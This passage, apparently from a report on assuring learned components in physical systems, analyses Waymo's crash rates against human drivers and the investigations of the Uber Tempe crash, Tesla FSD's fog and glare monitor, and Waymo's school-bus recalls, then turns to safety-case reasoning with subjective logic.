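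Other differences are harder to remove. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day. Its cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this is unlikely to explain much of the result, because airbags deploy in empty cars too and the airbag figure shows the same reduction. Newer vehicles do not explain it either. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models.

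### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the robotaxi data rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

Researchers started with 977 incidents that robotaxi companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and discarded about a quarter, for example because a person was driving. They read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They found that 159 incidents met this standard, and 64 of them involved a Waymo without a human driver.

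Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, so their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). The results differ between cities. The intervals in this table again come from the exact Poisson method.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
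| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | −76% | −66% to −84% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | −35% | −4% to −58% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | −71% | −37% to −89% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | +3% | −87% to +274% |

The Austin figure is almost uninformative, because two crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from far below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and had 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected for human drivers.

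The San Francisco figures are harder to reconcile. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the institute found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the gap may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco also differ. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's is 4.56 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the institute's 1.27. The benchmarks for the other two cities are almost the same, at 1.33 from both sources in Phoenix, and 1.69 from Waymo and 1.73 from the institute in Los Angeles.

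The choice of area probably explains much of this gap. Waymo gives the most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland. Waymo's choice seems fairer, since its cars did not drive in Oakland during the study. But even compared with the institute's lower rate for human drivers, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about half as high.

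The study also relies on subjective judgements, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the crash descriptions. Some types of crash have very few cases. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, for example, so the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Still, two methods with different weaknesses both found a large reduction, and only a very large error could account for all of it.

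Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer crashes than people does not make a fleet safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate cannot be calculated in the same way.

### What 271 million miles says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

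Human drivers in the institute's study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about 6.0 fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The more familiar national rate, which The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* gives as 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, would mean 3.4 deaths over the same distance. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, while the study's rate counts both cars as involved in a fatal crash. Waymo's record also counts crashes its cars were involved in, so it should be compared with the 6.0 figure.

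The Argument counted two such crashes by January 2026. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. In the second, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then hit the rider.

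Two fatal crashes give a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.2, assuming no others happened in the five areas by the end of June. Waymo's rate of fatal crashes could therefore be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. With one crash fewer, the top of the interval would have been 5.6, just under the human figure, so a single crash determines whether the interval includes that figure. Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles is nearly the distance Waymo has driven, but it applies only to a record with no deaths.

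Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human figure also includes drivers who were waiting at red lights, so excluding the two crashes would be fair only if those drivers were excluded too. The safety researcher Phil Koopman divides each death by the number of vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, compared with the 3.4 expected. This comparison looks much better for Waymo, but it still rests on two crashes.

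More driving should answer the question fairly soon. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would double in about 16 months. If the true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the human rate, the interval calculated from the doubled mileage would very likely exclude the human rate.

Commentators disagree about what to conclude in the meantime. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) treats the question as open. The Argument replies that injury and airbag data are already enough to answer it, because a car that rarely injures anyone seriously is unlikely to kill more people than average.

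That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that a similar share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo and for human drivers. The share could be higher for a learned component that usually brakes well but occasionally fails to detect someone and does not brake. Waymo's data contain no sign of this, though three serious crashes are too few to estimate the share. The Argument is probably right about city streets, but its case is weaker for freeways, which the comparison leaves out and where crashes happen at higher speeds.

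### Risks that a low average can hide

Waymo starts with no crash record in each new city. By June 2026, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area without a serious crash, which appears in its data as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same risk would have a 15% chance of having none. Less serious crashes are more informative. Waymo had about 7 crashes with injuries in Atlanta, compared with 56 expected, which is strong evidence of lower risk, but collecting it took millions of miles of driving in the city.

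An average crash rate can also conceal a higher rate in bad weather. None of the five areas gets much snow, and only 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on wet roads. No one publishes how many miles Waymo or human drivers cover in the wet, so a wet-road crash rate can't be calculated. If fog were present for 1% of Waymo's miles, and its cars had injury crashes there at three times the average human rate, about 31 crashes would have happened in fog. Those could easily be among the 183 that Waymo had, and the overall reduction would still be 82%.

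Software updates raise a similar problem, because Waymo's figures combine the miles of every release. At 17 million miles a month, its cars have about 11 crashes with injuries. If a new release doubled that number, the company would probably notice within a month. An increase of 30% would bring the total to 15, which already happens by chance about one month in six. Serious crashes are so much rarer that even if a release made them five times as frequent, there would be a 39% chance of a month without one.

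Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Federal investigators are also examining a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin (NTSB, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*). A car that does this repeatedly without hitting anyone keeps a clean crash record, even though it could hit a child the next time.

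A robotaxi can also cause harm by standing still. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked the road for emergency crews until a deputy constable got in and drove it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). Any harm from such a delay would not appear in Waymo's crash data.

### Judging by outcomes alone

These figures could be taken to suggest that interpretability is unnecessary. Insurers price human drivers by their records without being able to read their brains, and if Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, there seems to be no need to explain their neural networks either. London makes the same argument about medicine, and robotaxis now provide better data to support it than most AI-driven physical systems can.

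The crash records show that Waymo's cars have been safer than average human drivers on these streets. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how the networks detect pedestrians, and no available explanation could add much to it. A city can reasonably rely on it when deciding whether to let the current service continue.

A decision about the next release also assumes that future performance will resemble past performance. Waymo's record gives this assumption some support. At the end of 2025, after 170 million miles, its reduction in injury crashes was also 82%. If the reduction over the next 101 million miles had been only 70%, the cumulative reduction would have fallen to about 78%. Performance therefore seems to have held up through half a year of software changes and fleet growth. This is evidence that the company's process for approving releases works, but it cannot reveal a fault in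 a release that has not yet been on the road.

Waymo assesses each release before deployment with methods other than crash data. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether those methods worked, not as proof that the release is safe enough. Understanding the networks could give engineers some of the reasons they need to trust those methods.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is also difficult because a whole fleet can fail at once, while people mostly make mistakes one at a time. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A low crash rate up to that day would have been little help in predicting the failure. Such clusters of crashes would also make the Poisson intervals too narrow.

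Crash counts also give engineers little help in deciding what to fix. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of these happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so there is little reason to blame its software. But in one crash, the Waymo had stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed. A crash count includes both kinds of crash without distinguishing them, although only the second suggests a fault in perception.

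### Fleets that publish less

All of these comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that this makes other companies' crash rates impossible to know. Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not tell whether that number was high or low.

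Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Austin, publishes even less. In the federal data to mid-March 2026 that Understanding AI examined, Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none since August. It redacts almost everything important in its reports, including the description of what happened. A stretch without injury crashes could be a good sign or mean nothing, depending on the distance driven. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is about 3.3 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have a 4% chance of avoiding an injury crash over a million miles and a 52% chance over 200,000 miles.

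The same data include five injury crashes for Zoox, which operates in Las Vegas, and two for May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities. Some of these cars had a safety driver. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which prevented the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. Combining such crashes with those of driverless cars would mix software errors with errors by the person supervising the software.

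Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require companies to report mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised operation. They also want it to stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions and to record whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before each impact. These changes would let outsiders calculate a crash rate for every American fleet without reading hundreds of reports by hand. They would not help outsiders do the same for Apollo Go, which announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million miles without a driver. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and its censors take down posts about robotaxi crashes, according to Steven Shladover, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Understanding AI.

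## Investigations of individual failures

A detailed investigation of one failure can often recover information that a crash count leaves out, such as what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and how much time remained before the crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents to find their probable cause and makes recommendations. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can order a recall.

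### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report, HAR-19/03. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. With the same braking as the car in the foggy street, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

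The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, then "other", alternated between the two, and finally settled on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and predicted its path from the new label. It treated an "other" object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane. The sensors had followed her walking steadily across the road for several seconds, but the software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

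Even then the car did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before it could respond to a sudden hazard. The delay was meant to prevent emergency braking for false alarms. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

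When an object's classification changes from vehicle to bicycle within three seconds, it is a sign that perception is uncertain. A cautious design could have slowed the car for that reason alone, but Uber's design discarded this evidence. Investigators could give an exact description of this part of the failure because people had written the tracking rule and the delay as ordinary logic.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

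Uber's car carried radar and lidar as well as cameras. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when low sun, fog or dust has made the camera images unreliable and then warn the driver.

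At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 114 metres to stop. If the glare hides a stationary car, the driver needs the warning at least 3.9 seconds before the impact that would occur at that speed.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor meant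 to detect impaired visibility had no radar to compare with the camera images, so the same conditions could impair both the driving software and the monitor.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, and began work on an update to the monitor the day after reporting it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have had slightly more warning and still crashed, and Tesla gave no reason to expect any benefit in the other six. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate the update's general value. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share of affected crashes anywhere from 7% to 70%.

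In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. On the day it closed the first stage of its investigation, it opened a more detailed stage, called an engineering analysis, covering 3.2 million vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. It wrote that its concerns covered the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it added six recent incidents to examine.

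There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes for parts of the period as a result.

Suppose a company searches its records for events with three labels: collision, FSD in use and poor visibility. If each label is present in 80% of the cases where it belongs, independently of the others, the search finds only 51% of the crashes. The visibility label is the most problematic because, if it comes from the car's own monitor, the search will miss every crash in which the monitor failed to detect the fog, and those crashes matter most here. NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash avoids this problem by also including cases where a later assessment or a customer's complaint mentions poor visibility.

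### What the regulator still had to ask

More than 20 months after opening the investigation, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One asks Tesla to divide poor-visibility conditions into those that FSD detects and keeps driving in, those that it detects and hands over to the driver in, and those that it cannot detect.

The last group is the hardest to describe. Tesla can list the conditions in which the monitor failed in testing, but nobody can list the failures that testing hasn't revealed, for the same reason that no detector can be guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar input. Tesla could still use a partial list to restrict where FSD operates, though a short list might only reflect limited testing.

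The monitor itself appears to be a learned component. NHTSA asks about the training data for two versions, which it calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, including how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks how often each version raised true alarms, raised false alarms and missed problems, and where Tesla set the threshold. From these counts, the agency could calculate how well the monitor recognises bad images in Tesla's test set, but not whether the warnings come in time. A monitor that flags every foggy scene half a second before impact would still score perfectly. NHTSA therefore also asks how long the monitor takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, and how long the alert takes after that.

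Other requests concern false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether anyone studied the effect on drivers. It also wants details of every change since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, including any increase in missed hazards. A less noticeable alert could be sensible if most alerts are false, but it makes a true one easier to miss. Uber's one-second delay was also a response to false alarms.

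The agency is also looking into what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. Tesla had handed over a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA asked for the related emails, tests and safety assessments. The title is suggestive, but it does not show what evidence the document contained. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Making better use of the light that reaches the camera might well help against glare, but it would do less in fog or dust, which remove much of the contrast before the light reaches the lens.

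Drivers' expectations also matter, because FSD depends on a driver who is ready to take over. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. It quoted 15 public statements from Tesla, its chief executive Elon Musk or its website, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate.

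Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential, so the public may never see the list of conditions the system cannot recognise.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and must stay stopped until it has finished loading. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on before loading had finished. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

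Waymo's software had for some time included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, among them public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. From then on, the following could happen:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing.
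2. The software concluded, from the new predictions, that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older features responded by having the car move on.
4. The car drove past the bus while children could still be getting on or off.

Waymo did not describe the faulty predictions in more detail. If the new method tended to predict that a waiting bus was about to start moving, for example, a car stopped in front of it would seem to be in the way. Each part of the software was reasonable on its own, but the combination was dangerous. Similarly, the Boeing 777 out of Perth had a software flaw that caused no harm for years until something else changed.

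The recall report does not state whether the changed prediction method was a learned component. It may well have been, since automated cars often use neural networks for prediction. But hand-written code can also interact in ways its programmers did not expect, so the case is weak evidence about dangers specific to learned components.

In Waymo's first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring of the fleet. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo without a safety driver stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. The media reported this incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes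 the investigation. The agency had only this one report, but it noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing stopped school buses and traced it to the August software release. On 30 October, Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo did not say that it had also corrected the predictions, so a car may still predict that it is blocking the bus, but this should no longer make it leave.

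The fault's rarity may explain why nobody caught it before release. In the nine weeks between mid-September and the end of the rollout, the fleet drove about 18 million miles, and Waymo knows of 12 police or school citations linked to the fault, or one per 1.5 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a trial would need 4.5 million miles of representative driving for a 95% chance of producing one such event. The real figure is lower because not every violation led to a citation, but it would still be a lot of driving for each release. Simulated encounters with stopped buses could have exposed the fault with far less effort, but only if someone had rerun them after a change to prediction and included surrounding traffic that made the car appear to be in the way.

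The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students, but Waymo declined. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports the district's complaint that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The letter was premature, because the rollout only began that day and took 12 days. For the same reason, the five violations do not show that the fix failed. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

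Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company believed its updates had "meaningfully improved performance". The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it changed nothing on the road. Waymo stressed that no collision had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability does protect children, but their safety then depended on it alone. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street.

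### A remote worker's wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo had finished installing the fix, one of its empty vehicles passed another Austin school bus, apparently for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video.

A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo sent the company's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.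 A car behind it followed, making six vehicles that passed the stopped bus.

KnowNo, the method that lets a robot ask a person for help when its options are unclear, depends on the person being able to resolve the uncertainty. The Waymo stopped and asked a worker when it was uncertain, as such a method recommends, but the worker gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why, reported what the worker could see, or determined the probable cause.

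A car also has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Suppose its own perception makes it 90% certain that the bus is loading, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.98}\approx 16\%$$

If a 16% risk of driving past a bus full of children is too high, the car should wait, which takes perhaps a minute, or ask a second person. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows that even a very reliable helper should not always overrule a car that has good evidence of its own. Alternatively, the car may have had little confidence in either answer. In that case, following the worker in Michigan was reasonable, and the error was almost entirely the worker's.

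### Whether the fix worked

The Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November, it had put the average at 1.5 a week. At that rate, the roughly five weeks of school between its November letter and the new count would have produced seven or eight more violations, but the district reported five more. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the Austin figures give little evidence that the fix helped.

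In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, for 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. NHTSA will also investigate the causes of these later incidents.

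*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents came after the fix. Whether incidents became more or less frequent depends on how long the agency kept counting. If 60% came after the fix and the agency counted until the query opened, it compared nine weeks before the fix was complete with about 50 weeks after. The weekly rate would then have fallen by 73%, and the rate per mile by more, since the fleet was driving much further by then. If the agency stopped counting in mid-January, the later period lasted only about eight weeks, and the weekly rate would have risen by almost 70%. The total number of incidents, which the post says is confidential, would not settle this without their dates.

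Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If true, this is better evidence than the Austin count. There were at least 20 weeks of school between March and early November, and at the previous autumn's rate Waymo would have received more than 30 citations. The drop to zero is too large to be chance, but it could reflect a change in how often schools or police issue citations, which also depend on somebody recording the violation. Most likely, the November fix removed one cause of the behaviour but left others, and later changes dealt with at least some of those.

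On 30 November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall over closed lanes came five months after the one over construction zones. The cars had also left stops too soon at school buses. This is speculation, but if the causes were similar, a rule that covers only school buses was too narrow a repair.

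### Navigation errors in sinus surgery

Reuters reported in February 2026 on a medical device with a much less complete record. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning to the software in 2021. The FDA, the American medical regulator, had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before that, and it received at least 100 in the about four years after. At least ten people were injured in the later period. According to some of the reports, the system showed the instruments in the wrong place.

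The reports are unconfirmed and do not establish that the AI caused any of these injuries. Faulty tracking hardware or a poor match between the patient's scan and head can also put the wrong position on the screen. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the device when something went wrong. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, but greater use of the device, publicity or lawsuits could have increased reports without any change in the risk per operation. To separate these explanations, investigators would need the number of operations in each year and a log from each operation showing what the learned component contributed.

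### Unrecognised uncertainty and unpredicted behaviour

Tesla's crashes are the clearest examples of unrecognised uncertainty. The cameras had stopped providing reliable images, and neither the driving software nor its monitor detected this in time. A more accurate estimate of uncertainty would have given those drivers a chance to react. It would have helped less in Tempe, where the car's data already contained evidence of uncertainty but Uber's rules discarded it. It would not have helped on East Oltorf Street, where the car acted on its uncertainty and a person then gave it the wrong answer. Engineers who improve a confidence score therefore also have to check how the rest of the system uses it.

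The school bus violations of autumn 2025 are an example of the other problem, behaviour that nobody predicted. According to Waymo, the cars detected the buses correctly. A monitor that checked for poor images or unfamiliar scenes would probably not have raised an alert, because a stopped school bus on a sunny street is an ordinary sight.

Waymo's engineers could explain the behaviour in plain language within weeks, partly because the software has a distinct step that checks whether the car is blocking a priority vehicle. A car with a single network from camera to steering might have had no such step to find, and no simple rule to add as a repair. Waymo's engineers had the same access to the software when they released it in August, but they did not foresee the behaviour. Explaining a known failure is much easier than predicting an unknown one, because engineers know where to look once a failure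 has occurred.

The explanation also calls for some caution, because it comes from the company whose software failed and the later incidents raise the question of whether it was complete. The NTSB, an outside body, published its account of the Uber crash after a long investigation. NHTSA has not yet published a comparable account of why Tesla's monitor failed.

### What case reports cannot show about frequency

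A confirmed case can refute a claim that a car always stops for school buses, but it does not give a failure rate. For that, analysts need two more numbers:

$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\text{recorded cases}}{\text{share of cases recorded}\times\text{exposure}}$$

For the Tesla crashes, exposure means the miles that cars drove with FSD on in poor visibility. If exposure was between 10 million and 100 million miles, and the nine recorded crashes are between 20% and 100% of the true total, the rate could be anywhere from 0.09 to 4.5 crashes per million miles, a fifty-fold range. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would narrow the range, but the FSD total does not show how much of the driving took place in fog.

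The share of cases recorded depends on monitoring. The bus on East Oltorf Street had several outside cameras, including ones that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A school district without such cameras could have just as many violations and report none. Counts also differ in scope. Waymo's 12 citations are those it linked to one fault, while Austin's 19 violations include all those its school district documented, regardless of cause.

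Severe crashes can be the hardest to count. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla's automatic reporting system receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication equipment. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a separate inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. Reports that do arrive may still omit key information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary.

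Comparisons with human drivers have the same gap. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's. This does not show that human drivers are worse, because nobody counted the drivers who stopped for school buses elsewhere in Austin that morning. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report does not include the figures. Waymo's low crash rate does not measure how often its vehicles pass school buses, since none of these violations was a crash.

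A single failure reveals more about how widespread a fault is when the fault is in software than when it is in a mechanical part. When a brake hose bursts, investigators have to find out how many other cars have a bad hose. All 3,067 recalled Waymos had the faulty software release, so the first confirmed case already showed that the whole fleet was affected. It was still unknown how often a car would meet a stopped bus in traffic that made it seem to be in the way.

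## Combining the evidence in a safety case

Road mileage, proofs, experiments and investigations each leave gaps that another kind of evidence may fill. Developers combine them in a safety case, also called an assurance case. This is a structured, auditable argument, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A regulator can use it to see why the developers think a car is safe and challenge any step that looks weak.

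### How a claim rests on evidence

For the car in the foggy street, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe at up to 50 km/h when visibility is at least 165 metres. Engineers divide this into claims that they can support separately. Tests on labelled scenes might support the claim that perception detects pedestrians early enough, and a proof might support the claim that the braking guard stops the car in time. A third claim might be that the car detects denser fog and stops driving. Each claim depends on assumptions, such as that the test scenes resemble the town.

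In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd use a method that adds a separate confidence argument at each point where the safety case could be wrong. The context may be wrong if the town's fog is often denser than the engineers assumed. The evidence may be wrong if people labelled the scenes carelessly. The inference may fail even if the context and evidence are sound. For example, a high average detection rate does not rule out a long run of misses on one person.

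Interactions between components also cause problems at the inference step. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among components that all work as specified. The failure behind Waymo's school bus recall seems to have been partly of this kind.

Small doubts also add up. If a top-level claim depends on five sub-claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 25%.

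### A good test result with doubtful data

Burton and colleagues give an example of how doubts about evidence can change a conclusion. A learned component must succeed in at least 98% of cases, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. Engineers recheck 1,000 of the labels and find 3 wrong. The data supplier states that the data are 99.5% representative of real use, but nobody has checked this.

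The calculation uses subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief b, disbelief d and an uncommitted part u. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, compute them from r successes and s failures:

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Before any tests, all confidence is uncommitted. After 40,000 tests, only 0.005% is. Doubts about the evidence then enter as a discount. If the engineers' belief in the evidence is t, the new values are

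$$b'=t\,b,\qquad d'=t\,d,\qquad u'=1-t\,(b+d)$$

The discount moves confidence into the uncommitted part and does not turn successes into failures, because a test with an unreliable label is weak evidence of either. The final estimate, b′ + u′/2, counts half of the uncommitted part as success.

For the labels, t is 997/1,002, or 0.995. For the supplier's data, setting t to 0.99, slightly below the supplier's own figure, gives the example's result of 98.76%. The table shows the calculation with these values.

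| Evidence included | Estimated success rate | Lower end of 95% interval | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 99.50% | 99.4% | 40,000 |
| With the label check | 99.25% | 98.2% | 395 |
| With the doubt about the supplier's data | 98.76% | 96.3% | 131 |

The last column shows how many fully trusted tests would leave the same share of confidence uncommitted. The estimate still meets the 98% target, but the lower bound no longer does, so the engineers cannot yet confidently claim that the component is good enough.

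Even with four million tests and the same pass rate, the lower bound would stay at 96.3%, because the doubt is about the data rather than the number of tests. If checking the supplier's data raised t to 0.999, the bound would rise to about 98.0%.

A more direct calculation gives a slightly different result. Suppose the supplier's figure is correct and means that the tests cover 99.5% of what the component will meet. In the worst case, the component always fails on the rest, and every wrong label hides a failure. If 0.9% of the labels are wrong, about the highest rate compatible with 3 errors in 1,000, the success rate is still 98.1%, just above the target. If the tests cover only 98%, it drops to 96.6%. By either method, somebody should check the supplier's data before anyone runs another test.

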